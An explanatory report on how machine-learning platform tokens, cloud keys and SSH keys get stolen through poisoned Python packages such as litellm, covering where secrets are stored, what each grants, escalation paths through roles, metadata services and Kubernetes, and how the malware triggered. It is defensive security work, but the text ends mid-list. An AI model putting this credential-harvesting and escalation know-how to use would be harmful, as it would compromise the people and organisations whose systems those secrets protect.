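# Theft of machine-learning platform tokens and cloud keys as the first stage of an intrusion

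## Secrets on machines used for machine learning

Programs that train and run machine-learning models frequently log in to other services, such as a store of model weights, a cloud provider, or a website that charts the progress of training. They prove their identity with secrets, which are strings of characters such as passwords, tokens and keys. An attacker who gets hostile code onto a machine running these programs can copy the secrets there and use them to log in to the same services from elsewhere. This theft is the first stage of an intrusion, though the attacker may get no further.

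A case from March 2026 shows that malware can reach a machine with little action from its owner. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, had a code editor that started a small helper program in the background. The helper depended on litellm, a Python library that gives programs one interface to many providers of AI models. The installer had no instructions about which version of litellm to use, so it fetched the newest, which attackers had uploaded minutes before. McMahon recounts in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* that the laptop then froze under about 11,000 processes. A bug in the malware caused the freeze, and without it there would have been nothing to notice. Even that many processes looked partly normal, because McMahon had raised the laptop's process limit for machine-learning work.

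FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists private keys for remote machines, credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, database passwords and command history among the malware's targets. The company reported minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data. It advised everyone else to treat every credential on an affected machine as compromised.

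### Why programs carry secrets

A program running alone can't type a password or confirm a login on a phone as a person can, so the service issues it a token to present with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything else. More broadly, a "bearer secret" is any secret that works for whoever presents it.

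This arrangement began as a safety measure. A program that holds a token doesn't need the user's password, and the token can allow less access and expire sooner. But the service can't distinguish the user from a thief who has the token.

Two of the most important secrets in machine learning are SSH keys, which let people and programs log in to remote machines, and the secret half of an AWS key (AWS is Amazon's cloud business). Neither is strictly a bearer token, because neither travels over the network. The program uses the key to compute a signature, which the service checks, so someone who intercepts a request doesn't obtain the key. This distinction matters very little for theft from an infected machine, because a thief who copies the key file can usually sign whatever they like, although a passphrase on an SSH key makes this harder.

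The scope of a secret is the set of actions and resources it permits. On Hugging Face, the main public host of models and datasets, an owner can limit a token to a single model (Hugging Face, *User access tokens*). Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a service refuses any request that exceeds the token's scope or uses an expired token.

Tokens and keys vary widely in how long they last. The sample token in the standard lasts one hour. AWS's long-term keys have no expiry date, and the company recommends against using them. The token from Hugging Face's browser login expires after a while, but the software renews it for as long as the user keeps working.

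Revoking a secret makes it stop working before it would otherwise expire, and rotating a secret means revoking it and then issuing a replacement. Deleting the file that holds a secret does neither, since a copy on someone else's computer still works.

### Which machines hold which secrets

Six kinds of secret are common on machines used for machine learning. Of the storage places in the table, an environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, and a .env file is a text file of such values that developers keep in a project folder.

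| Secret | Purpose | Usual places |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face token | Downloading and uploading models and datasets | File in the home directory; environment variable |
| Experiment-tracker key | Sending records of training runs to a service such as Weights & Biases | File in the home directory; environment variable |
| Cloud key | Using storage and machines at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure | File in the home directory; environment variable |
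| SSH key | Logging in to remote machines and code hosts | Folder in the home directory |
| GitHub token | Reading and changing source code | Credential store of the version-control program git; build-system settings |
| Key for paid AI models | Sending requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense | .env file; environment variable; settings of editors and AI agents |

A laptop can hold all six. The AWS command-line tool writes long-term keys to a plain text file in the user's home directory. Companies that use single sign-on avoid that file, but the tool still caches the sign-on token in a neighbouring folder. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the company's own tool saves its token to a file in the home directory and, on request, puts a second copy in git's credential store. By default, the token shares a folder with the downloaded models, according to Hugging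 Face's *Environment variables*. A team that moves the whole folder to a shared disk to avoid downloading the same weights twice also moves the token there.

Laptops also hold browser sessions. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie that identifies the user on later visits. This cookie is also a bearer secret. Anyone who copies it can often skip the password and the phone confirmation, because the owner has already completed both.

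AI assistants have added more places where keys can be found. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a prompt, a notebook or a tool's settings can spread into conversation history, logs, generated code and error messages, all of which are meant to keep information rather than hide it.

A hosted notebook is a web page in which a researcher writes code that runs on a provider's machine. Google's version, Colab, has a vault for secrets, so that people can share a notebook without sharing their keys. According to a copy of its source code at GeneNetwork, the Hugging Face library looks for the user's token first in that vault, then in an environment variable, then in a file. After the first read, it keeps the token in memory for the rest of the session. The vault protects well against careless sharing,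 but probably much less against a malicious library that the notebook loads, since that library runs in the same session that holds the token.

GPU servers, which have the graphics processors needed for training, are often in a cloud provider's data centre. Programs on them can get temporary cloud credentials from a metadata service, an address inside the machine. No one has to save a key to disk, and the credentials usually expire within hours. But AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that potentially any software on the machine can read what the service provides. Malware that stays on the machine can request new credentials when the old ones expire.

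On other GPU servers, all members of a laboratory log in under one account. zqbi described such a server in *Wandb disable local api key storage*, a question on the Weights & Biases forum. zqbi had supplied an API key inside a training script, but the software still saved it to the account's shared key file, overwriting a key that may have belonged to a colleague. The reply was that the file could not usefully hold several keys, and that people on shared machines should set the key in the environment or in the login call.

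A cluster is a group of machines under common management. Researchers usually connect by SSH to a login machine and submit jobs from there to the rest. Mila's *Track Experiments with Weights & Biases (WandB)*, a guide for users of the Montreal AI institute's cluster, has each researcher log in to the tracker once on the login machine. This saves the key in a file in the researcher's home directory, and later jobs reuse it until someone rotates it. On clusters whose computing machines have no internet connection, jobs store their records locally and the researcher uploads them from the login machine afterwards. Cutting the computing machines off from the internet therefore doesn't protect the key, which is stored on a machine that is online and shared by many people.

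The last machine that commonly holds secrets is the build system, which automatically tests and publishes software when someone changes the code. It needs permission to read the code, publish the result and often deploy it in a cloud account, so it holds secrets for all three. It also runs a lot of software written by other people. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that security scanners, which many projects run inside their build systems, need broad access to settings and memory. An attacker who hijacks a scanner gets the same access.

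eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that, after the litellm attack, the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen material that included 118,829 dumps from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains. These figures don't show how many of the stolen secrets still worked or whether anyone used them.

The one decent measurement of how many secrets a machine holds comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets. It analysed data from 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through JavaScript packages in late 2025. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets, and that each live one appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine. Removing a secret from one settings file therefore probably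 leaves several copies elsewhere on the machine.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) adds that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5% more than a hundred. Of these machines, 59% were build machines, although GitGuardian uses the figures to show how many secrets are on a typical developer's workstation. The counts per machine also add up to well over 100,000, several times the number of different secrets, so they must include repeated copies or the same secret on many machines. The victims were software developers in general, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for machine-learning teams.

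### Why machine-learning work gathers secrets

Machine-learning teams can be expected to hold at least as many secrets as other software teams, because training a single model can involve five companies. The data may be stored on AWS, the starting weights on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub, while a fourth company rents out the processors and a fifth records the results. These services don't generally accept one another's logins, so the machine that trains the model needs a separate secret for each.

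MosaicML's *Weights & Biases* instructs customers to register their tracker key with the training platform, which then passes it to each training run as an environment variable. The platform's computers therefore hold a key to another company's service. Anyscale's platform spreads work over many machines, and one method in its guide, *Weights and Biases*, requires the customer to copy the key file to every worker.

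Anyscale describes a cloud provider's secrets manager, a service that stores secrets and releases them on request, as the more secure choice. It avoids scattering secrets across files, but the cluster still needs permission to read from it, and hostile code on the cluster may be able to use that permission. According to Trend Micro, the malware in litellm contained code to request secrets from AWS's secrets manager.

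Training jobs also run unattended. They can last for days, and they may stop for a higher-priority job and restart overnight, when no one is there to type a password. The login tool described in Weights & Biases' *wandb login* therefore tries an environment variable, then a settings file, then the key file in the home directory, before asking the user. Weights & Biases' *Environment variables* recommends using an environment variable for automated runs. Encrypting the disk doesn't help much, because if a job can read the secret without a person present, so can any other program running under the same account.

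Software that connects applications to AI models concentrates secrets further. Companies use litellm as a gateway that receives requests from all their applications and passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so it needs a working key for each provider. Trend Micro argues that this made litellm unusually valuable to hijack, even though the attackers do not appear to have been targeting AI companies in particular.

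### Malicious packages and infostealers

A malicious package is a software library containing hostile code. Some are fakes with names close to those of well-known libraries. Others are genuine libraries that an attacker has hijacked, usually by stealing the access needed to publish new versions. PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, traces the hijacking of litellm in its *Incident Report* (2026) to a publishing token exposed through a compromised security scanner called Trivy. In April 2026 PyTorch Lightning, a library that many researchers use to organise training code, was also hijacked. In their advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed either of two versions to replace all API keys, access tokens, SSH keys and service-account credentials that might have been exposed. The litellm advisory on the Openwall mailing list (2026) was just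 as broad. Victims often did not choose the library themselves, because installers also fetch the other libraries a program depends on. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads of the poisoned litellm in 46 minutes, though this is not the number of people who downloaded it.

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and key files from a computer and sends them to an attacker. It typically reaches a personal computer through a fake installer, pirated software or a deceptive advertisement, and the victim need not be a programmer. The data taken from one computer is called a stealer log. Criminals trade these logs, so the person who uses the stolen data may not be the one who stole it, and may have different aims.

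The terms "malicious package" and "infostealer" overlap, because the first describes how hostile code arrives and the second describes what it does. The code inside litellm, for example, did much of what an infostealer does. In practice, the two reach different machines. A malicious package runs wherever someone installs it, including build systems and clusters where no one ever opens a browser. An infostealer mostly lands on laptops and home computers, where it finds browser sessions as well as key files.

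### From a stolen secret to an intrusion

The consequences of a theft depend on the secret's scope, how long it keeps working and what the attacker wants. A token that can only download one public model is worth almost nothing, while a cloud key with administrator rights, stolen from the same laptop, may give access to all the cloud storage where the company keeps its training data, checkpoints and finished weights. If the owner revokes that key within an hour, the thief may never get to use it. A thief who wants money may ignore the models and look for other things to steal. The litellm malware, for example, also searched for cryptocurrency wallets.

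Attackers sometimes use stolen secrets to reach other systems, as they did in moving from Trivy to litellm. But an analysis of malware can only establish what the code was built to copy. To learn whether anyone successfully used the stolen secrets, investigators need records from the services that accept them. When Trend Micro published its account, there was no public confirmation that anyone had done so with the secrets stolen through litellm.

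## What each kind of secret lets its holder do

A stolen secret lets a thief do whatever the service permits its holder to do. Services such as Hugging Face and AWS publish most of their rules, so we can work out the most a thief could do without knowing whether anyone used the secret. Their documentation doesn't show what thieves actually do, and many probably use only a small part of their access.

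### Hugging Face tokens

Hugging Face has three types of access token. A read token lets its holder download every repository the owner can read, including private ones that belong to the owner or to any organisation the owner has joined. (An organisation is a shared account, typically for a company or laboratory.) A write token also lets its holder change every repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions that the owner picks. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for software in production because they do less damage if leaked.

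The owner's role in each organisation also limits what a token can do. If a researcher has only a read role at a company, a thief with the researcher's write token can download the company's models but can't change them, though the thief can overwrite the researcher's own models. Write tokens can therefore vary widely in value. Hugging Face lets programs list a token's scopes, according to GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token*, so a thief can check what a stolen token allows and a company can work out how serious a leak is.

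A thief who downloads a private model keeps the copy even after the owner revokes the token. If the thief uploads an altered model, it can harm everyone who downloads it later, but the owner can usually restore an earlier version because repositories keep a history of changes. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets for files such as training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Buckets don't keep a history, so if someone overwrites a checkpoint, the team may need a copy from elsewhere.

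Hugging Face keeps large files in a separate storage system called Xet, which has its own tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, a program can get a Xet token to read or write in a repository only if its ordinary token already allows that access, so a thief can't use Xet to get around the limits on a stolen token.

Organisations on Hugging Face's paid Team and Enterprise plans can limit what a stolen token exposes. Administrators can sort repositories into groups and give each member a role in each group, as *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains. A member with the "contributor" role can create repositories and change only those, while a member with the "write" role can change, rename or delete any repository in the group. People outside the group can't see its private repositories. If a company splits 200 private models evenly into ten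 groups, a token stolen from someone in one group exposes 20 of them. An administrator can also set a group to include every member automatically, which removes most of this protection.

The same plans let administrators restrict which tokens an organisation accepts. By default, it accepts every type from its members. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes two stricter settings. The first refuses read and write tokens and accepts only fine-grained ones. The second also requires an administrator to approve each fine-grained token before it works on the organisation's repositories. Tokens that administrators create for themselves skip this approval, although administrators' accounts have the widest access.

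An organisation's administrator can later deny a token, which is reversible, or revoke it, which is permanent and requires an Enterprise plan. Either step blocks the token only in that organisation, so a thief could still use it on the owner's personal repositories and in any other organisation the owner has joined. The owner can disable the token everywhere by deleting it, and anyone who has a copy can do so by reporting it to Hugging Face.

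A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. In July 2026 Hugging Face introduced five ready-made sets of permissions for these tokens, one of which is "Full Access" (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). An organization that accepts only fine-grained tokens could therefore still have very broad ones in use unless someone reviews them.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists two changes from June 2026 that concern build systems. The first added service accounts, which are identities for automated jobs. The organisation owns them instead of an employee, and they can only have fine-grained tokens. The second lets a build system publish models without a stored token. The build provider, such as GitHub, issues a signed statement describing the job, and Hugging Face checks it and returns a token that lasts one hour and can write to one repository. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* contrasts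 this with a personal token, which works until someone revokes it.

Malware on a build machine would then find no long-lived Hugging Face token to steal, though malware running during the job could presumably use the short-lived one. Part of the risk moves to GitHub. The model's owner specifies which code repository may publish the model, and can add conditions on the branch and the build script. If the owner doesn't add them, anyone who can run build jobs in that repository can probably replace the model without holding a Hugging Face secret.

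### Experiment-tracker keys

A personal key for Weights & Biases (W&B) lets its holder act as the key's owner in every team the owner has joined. W&B also offers enterprise customers service accounts, whose keys suit automated jobs. W&B's *Service accounts* says that a team key lets its holder read and write in all of one team's projects, while an organisation key extends this access to every team's projects. Neither key covers restricted projects unless a project administrator adds the service account. W&B recommends team keys where possible.

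Someone using a service key can attribute a run to a person on the team by supplying that person's username. This feature lets colleagues who share an automated job see who started it. Once the key has leaked, investigators can't treat the username on a run as proof of who created it.

Service accounts on Comet, a competing tracker, have the same permissions as an organisation's administrator, with full read and write access to all workspaces, according to Comet's *Service accounts*. A Comet service key stolen from one build machine therefore exposes the whole company's records, whereas a W&B team key would expose one team's.

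Many teams use trackers to store datasets and finished models, which W&B calls artifacts, as well as charts. If a team uploads a checkpoint to a project, a thief who can read the project can generally download the checkpoint too. A team can instead keep the file in its own cloud bucket and register only a reference. W&B then records the file's address, size and checksum, but downloading the file requires separate permission from the cloud provider, so a stolen tracker key reveals where the file is stored without giving access to it.

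Some customers have W&B store uploaded files in a bucket that the customer owns. W&B's servers can access the bucket and give users temporary links to individual files, so a tracker key is enough to download them. A stolen tracker key can therefore expose weights in a company's own AWS account if W&B is set up to issue these links.

A thief with write access to a tracker could also add their own version of a model to a project. Automated jobs often fetch the newest version, so the next job might load the thief's.

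### AWS keys and roles

In AWS, a user is a permanent identity that can have long-lived keys, while a role is an identity without long-lived keys that people and programs take on for a limited time. Policies attached to each identity list the actions it may perform and the resources it may use. AWS refuses any action that no policy allows, and an explicit ban in one policy overrides permission in another.

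A long-lived AWS key has no typical level of access. It may belong to a user who can only write log files or to the account's root user, who can do nearly everything, and its format is the same in both cases. A policy can also restrict the network addresses from which AWS accepts requests, which makes a copy of the key of little use on the thief's own computer.

To take on an AWS role, a program sends a request signed with the credentials it already has. AWS checks the role's trust policy, which lists the identities that may use the role. If the role is in a different AWS account, the caller's own policies must also allow the request. AWS then returns temporary credentials, which last one hour by default and twelve hours at most. While using them, the program has the role's permissions instead of its own.

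A cloud key that can't open any storage bucket directly may still let its holder assume a role that can open dozens. Anyone who judges a leaked key only by its own user's permissions will underestimate the damage, especially where one role can assume another. Someone who steals only a role's temporary credentials loses its permissions when they expire.

A user who is allowed to start a new machine and attach a powerful role to it can also gain that role's permissions indirectly, by using the metadata service from inside the machine. This works even if the role's trust policy doesn't list the user. For this reason, AWS makes attaching a role a separate permission, but administrators can easily include it when they grant broad rights to a training team.

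Access to a bucket consists of several permissions, which AWS grants separately:

| Action | AWS permission |
|---|---|
| See the names of the files in a bucket | s3:ListBucket |
| Download a file | s3:GetObject |
| Upload a file, or replace one with the same name | s3:PutObject |
| Delete a file | s3:DeleteObject |

A training job usually needs to read data and write checkpoints but seldom needs to delete anything. Giving it only those rights takes some care, whereas AWS has a ready-made policy that allows every storage action on every bucket in the account. A thief who gets a key with that policy can copy the training data, replace the weights and delete the rest.

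Someone who can download files but not list them has to know a file's exact name. This is weak protection for training buckets because software often names checkpoints by step number, and an experiment tracker may have recorded the full address. Encrypting the bucket with a key the company manages in AWS's key service can protect it better, because a thief then also needs permission to decrypt with that key, and a separate policy can withhold that permission.

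Google Cloud and Azure work similarly but use different names. Programs on Google Cloud run as service accounts. A service account can have a long-lived key file, or another identity with the right permission can impersonate it and receive a token that usually lasts an hour. Google's standard viewer role for storage lets a program list and read files, and its creator role lets a program upload new files but not read or replace existing ones.

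Azure's closest equivalent to a role attached to a machine is a managed identity. As on AWS, an attacker who controls the machine can request short-lived tokens from the metadata service, according to *Steal Application Access Token* by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods. Azure storage accounts also have account keys, each of which gives full access to all the data in the account.

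### SSH keys and Kubernetes service accounts

An SSH key lets its holder log in to an account on a machine and do whatever that account can do. The key has no built-in list of permissions, but administrators can restrict it to certain network addresses or to a single command. They probably seldom do this for keys that researchers use every day.

A thief who logs in to a cluster with a researcher's SSH key can read and change the researcher's files, read the datasets and checkpoints that the laboratory shares with its members, and submit jobs. The machines in a cluster often share the same home directory, including its list of accepted keys, so the key may also work on the training machines behind the login machine. The thief can also read any other secrets in that directory, such as the tracker key that Mila's users save there, even if those secrets were never on the infected laptop.

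Code hosts also accept SSH keys. A deploy key is an SSH key that GitHub links to one repository rather than a person. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* warns that anyone who has the private half can read the repository, or write to it if the settings allow. Removing an employee from the organisation doesn't disable a deploy key that the employee copied. A holder can also use one secret to create another. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* notes that SSH keys created with a fine-grained token keep working after an administrator revokes the token.

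Many clusters run Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across machines in isolated packages called containers. By default, each container receives a token for a service account, the identity it uses to send requests to the cluster's control system. MITRE describes how an attacker who compromises a container can take this token and use it to send commands. It advises against supplying the token to containers that don't need one.

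A new service account can do almost nothing. Administrators give it rights to read, list, create or delete specific kinds of object, either across the cluster or within one namespace (a named section of the cluster). Some of these rights allow more than their names suggest. The right to list secrets in a namespace also lets the holder read their contents. The right to start containers is broader still, because the holder can start one under any service account in the namespace and so act as that account. Training platforms often have this right because they need to start containers.

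Companies can also link a Kubernetes service account to a cloud role, so a training job can read its bucket without a stored key. This is safer than copying a long-lived key into the job, but an attacker who controls the container may be able to reach the cloud storage from the cluster.

### The access graph

One secret often leads to another, so it helps to draw the permissions as a graph. The nodes are identities (such as tokens, users, roles and accounts on machines) and assets (such as repositories and buckets). An arrow from one identity to another means the first can act as the second, and an arrow from an identity to an asset means the identity can read that asset.

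The reach of a stolen secret *s* is the set of assets that a thief can get to by following the arrows:

R(s) = { a : s →* i, and i can read a }

Here *a* is an asset, *i* is an identity, and →* means zero or more "can act as" steps. The reach of a laptop is the union of the reaches of all its secrets, so an asset that a thief can get to in two ways counts once. A machine is within reach if the thief can act as an account on it.

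In this hypothetical example, a researcher's laptop holds a Hugging Face write token, an AWS key and an SSH key. The researcher has five private repositories and a write role in a laboratory's organisation, which has 40 more. All the numbers below are also made up.

| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face write token | can read | 45 private repositories |
| AWS key | can read | Buckets 1 and 2 |
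| AWS key | can act as | Role "Data" |
| Role "Data" | can read | Buckets 3 to 8 |
| SSH key | can act as | Researcher's account on the login machine |
| Account on the login machine | can act as | Researcher's account on each of 12 training machines |
| Account on the login machine | can act as | Role "Cluster" |
| Role "Cluster" | can read | Buckets 7 to 10 |

The thief can reach 45 repositories, 13 machines and ten buckets. The AWS key leads to eight of the buckets, two directly and six through the Data role. The SSH key leads to two of those eight and to buckets 9 and 10, which no AWS secret on the laptop opens.

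Suppose that, before the theft, the researcher had replaced the write token with a fine-grained one that could read only a single model, and an administrator had then removed the AWS key's permission to take on the Data role.

| Situation | Repositories | Buckets | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 | 10 | 13 |
| After narrowing the Hugging Face token | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| After also removing the Data role from the AWS key | 1 | 6 | 13 |

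Narrowing the token greatly reduces the thief's access to the repositories but doesn't affect access to anything else. It also stops the thief from changing models, which a count of "can read" arrows doesn't show. The Data role opens six buckets, but removing it protects only four, because the thief can still reach buckets 7 and 8 through the login machine. An administrator who looked only at the AWS key's permissions would expect removing the role to protect all six.

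Removing the SSH key from the original laptop, and changing nothing else, would have left 45 repositories, eight buckets and no machines.

The result also depends on forgotten secrets. If the researcher once saved the old write token on the login machine and never revoked it, a thief with the SSH key can find it there, and the number of repositories the thief can reach returns to 45.

A real graph would be much harder to draw. The permissions are spread over several companies' systems, and no single administrator can see all of them. Some arrows exist only at certain times, for instance while a job is running. Write access can create arrows that appear in no policy, since some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. A thief who replaces such a file may gain control of the next machine that loads it.

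Platforms don't always enforce their written rules. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that Hugging Face did not invalidate a hosted application's access tokens when the application changed owner, so someone could create a token before the change and use it to get into the application after it belonged to another person.

The counts also treat all assets alike, even though one of the ten buckets might hold the finished weights of an unreleased model while the other nine hold old logs. A thief would still need time and some understanding of the victim's systems to find these paths.

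### How RAND and MITRE classify credential theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways of attacking model weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Two of the categories are "Compromising Existing Credentials" and "Running Unauthorized Code". An attack like the one on litellm falls into both, because hostile code first runs on the victim's machine and the thief may then use the stolen secrets. RAND warns that strong protection in one category doesn't make up for gaps in another, and that a single poorly protected copy of the weights can undo the protection of the rest.

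The study defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. At level 2, companies should keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. It calls for giving fewer people access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying harder. RAND points out that measures against insiders also help against outsiders who have broken into an employee's devices. In the access graph, such software replaces "can read" with a weaker form of access, so a thief with the employee's credentials might be able to run the model but not download it.

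The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some thought the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

A later RAND report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build and train models well, and lists 44 attack vectors. RAND considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread over many places. GitHub tokens and tracker keys probably matter more for stealing insights than for stealing weights, since training code and the records of past runs contain much of this knowledge.

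MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer systems, lists stealing a token and using a stolen token as separate techniques. Both techniques appear in *TeamPCP (G1056)*, the entry for the criminal group that MITRE holds responsible for hijacking litellm. The entry also records the theft of SSH keys and cloud secrets.

The other catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), covers attacks on AI systems. MITRE added a category for credential theft in October 2023 and one for lateral movement two years later. Lateral movement means using access found on one compromised machine or account to reach others. The category's description mentions model registries (stores of finished models), experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as likely destinations.

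MITRE's ATLAS technique *Unsecured Credentials* covers secrets that attackers find in text files, command history, environment variables and private key files. Newer entries describe how an attacker may read the keys in an AI agent's settings or, as in *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, use the agent's own tools to search a company's documents and code for more secrets.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. "Realized" means attackers have used it against AI systems in real incidents, and "demonstrated" means someone has shown it to work in a realistic test. The July 2026 version rates the use of stolen application tokens as demonstrated only. That seems inconsistent with the ATT&CK entry on TeamPCP, which describes the group using stolen tokens to insert malicious code into build systems and take data from cloud environments. The ATLAS rating may be out of date, or MITRE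 may not count those victims as AI systems.

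## What analysis of the malicious code shows

Platform rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen secret. Security researchers analyze malicious packages to find out which secrets thieves try to collect. They usually download a copy from the registry and read the code without running it, a method called static analysis. Attackers often compress or encode the hostile part, so researchers have to decode it first. In dynamic analysis, researchers run the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts.

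Reading the code can reveal steps that a test run would miss. For example, code that looks for Kubernetes tokens may do nothing on a test machine outside a cluster. A test run helps more when the package downloads further code from the internet, because the package doesn't contain that code.

Researchers can also compare a release with the project's public source code. According to Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026), attackers published litellm 1.107.0, a hostile version, in October 2026 with the help of three stolen GitHub tokens. Kunal Singh of the security company SafeDep compared this version with the public code. His *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that all but five files in the release's source archive matched. Four of the differences were harmless and also appeared in earlier clean releases.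 The fifth was an extra line in a settings file that made the build tool add a folder of files to the finished package.

The source archive did not include that folder, so someone who read only the archive would have seen nothing odd except the line. The finished package contained the three hostile files, and all three were in its list of contents.

Checking the package's signature would not have helped. The project's real release system had built and signed the package, so its signature and record of origin both looked correct (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

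In March 2026, the first clues to the earlier attack on litellm were simpler. According to OpenSourceMalware's *teampcp litellm pypi supply chain attack*, someone who had installed nanobot-ai, which depends on litellm, noticed an unfamiliar file among the installed libraries. The file also appeared in the package's list of contents.

### Three triggers

Installing a Python package can trigger hostile code inside it. Some packages include a build script that the installer runs, and an attacker can put hostile code in that script. The code then runs on the machine where the package is being installed and can take whatever secrets are there at the time. Many packages come already built and have no such script.

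Another trigger is import, when a program loads the library to use it. The hostile code then runs inside that program and can read the secrets the program received when it started. Code triggered this way never runs if the package is installed but not used.

The last trigger is Python starting up. Each time Python starts, it looks in the folder of installed libraries for certain startup files and runs the instructions in them. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* describes this as a well-documented feature of the language that attackers keep using because it runs their code without any program having to import it.

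A startup file affects every program that uses the same Python installation. For example, a researcher might install litellm in a laboratory's shared environment for one small script. If a colleague later starts a training run in that environment, Python runs the startup file under the colleague's account, even though the training program never imports litellm. The hostile code can then read the colleague's files and any tokens that the training job received as environment variables.

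Singh writes that the October code ran whenever any Python process started on the machine, but Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of several analyses, limits it to the environment that contains the package. Park's narrower account is probably right, because developers often keep several Python environments on one computer, each with its own folder of libraries. A container usually has only one environment, so the distinction rarely matters there.

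Startup files also make cleanup harder. Python's standard package installer, pip, is itself a Python program, so a victim who uses it to check the installed version of litellm or replace the bad one starts Python and runs the hostile code again. Park therefore advises deleting the hostile files before reinstalling.

The two malicious litellm versions from March had different triggers. Version 1.82.7 had to be imported, while installing 1.82.8 was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs litellm as a gateway (LiteLLM, 2026, *Security Update*), so programs that used only the rest of the library may have escaped it. Version 1.82.8 had the same code in that file and added a startup file.

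That startup file is also why Callum McMahon's laptop froze. The hostile code launched a second copy of Python to do its work. The second copy ran the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine had thousands of them.

### The torchtriton package of 2022

An early case involved PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. PyTorch's nightly test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. Nobody had registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to register it and upload a fake. The installer then downloaded the PyPI copy instead of the project's own. PyTorch's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain* (2022) warned everyone who had used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022.

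The malicious program in the fake package ran on import. PyTorch didn't import the package by default, so some people who installed it probably never ran the program. The program collected the computer's name, the username and all environment variables. It also copied git settings, the contents of the SSH folder and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It then sent everything out through DNS lookups.

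The program had no list of machine-learning services, even though almost all its victims worked with PyTorch. It could still have taken a Hugging Face token or an experiment-tracker key from environment variables or a file in the home directory.

The attacker left a notice presenting the package as research into a known weakness in how installers choose packages. In it, the attacker mentioned collecting only details such as the computer's name and the current folder. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, pointed out that the program also took SSH keys and other files. Without an analysis of the code, victims would have had to rely on the attacker's account of what it took.

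### litellm in March 2026

StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, decoded both March versions of litellm and found the same hostile code in each, with only the trigger differing. It divides the attack into three stages. The code first collects secrets. It then encrypts them and sends them to a domain the attacker controls. Finally, it installs a backdoor, a hidden program that lets the attacker keep using the machine.

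FutureSearch reports that the code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. LiteLLM's list adds environment variables and Kubernetes tokens. FutureSearch also reports that the code requested credentials from the metadata service, so it didn't depend on the owner having saved a cloud key on disk. The code sent the data to a domain whose name resembled the project's own.

According to StepSecurity, the backdoor could spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster. FutureSearch reports that if the code found a service-account token, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and then start a container with full privileges on each machine. The cluster would reject these requests if the service account lacked the necessary permissions, and a gateway that only forwards requests to AI models has no obvious need for them.

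None of this is specific to machine learning. Trend Micro links the attack to a campaign that also hit JavaScript packages, Docker images, GitHub's build system and code editor extensions. An attacker who uses similar code against so many kinds of developers has good reason to look for secrets most of them hold, such as cloud and SSH keys.

### litellm in October 2026

Several companies analyzed version 1.107.0 within days. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) identifies Python startup files as the trigger and describes two functions, stealing credentials and loading further code from a remote server. Singh describes the same two functions. All seven builds of the package, which cover Linux, macOS and Windows, contained the startup trigger. The attackers also put the malicious files into litellm's official Docker images, which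 companies often use to run the gateway. The March attack had not affected those images.

The most detailed list of targets comes from Upwind, the security company that first reported the attack. As Park summarises it, the code collected:

- passwords and cookies saved in browsers
- SSH keys, and the history of commands typed in a terminal or a database
- credentials for AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Kubernetes, Docker and GitHub
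- .env files and private key files
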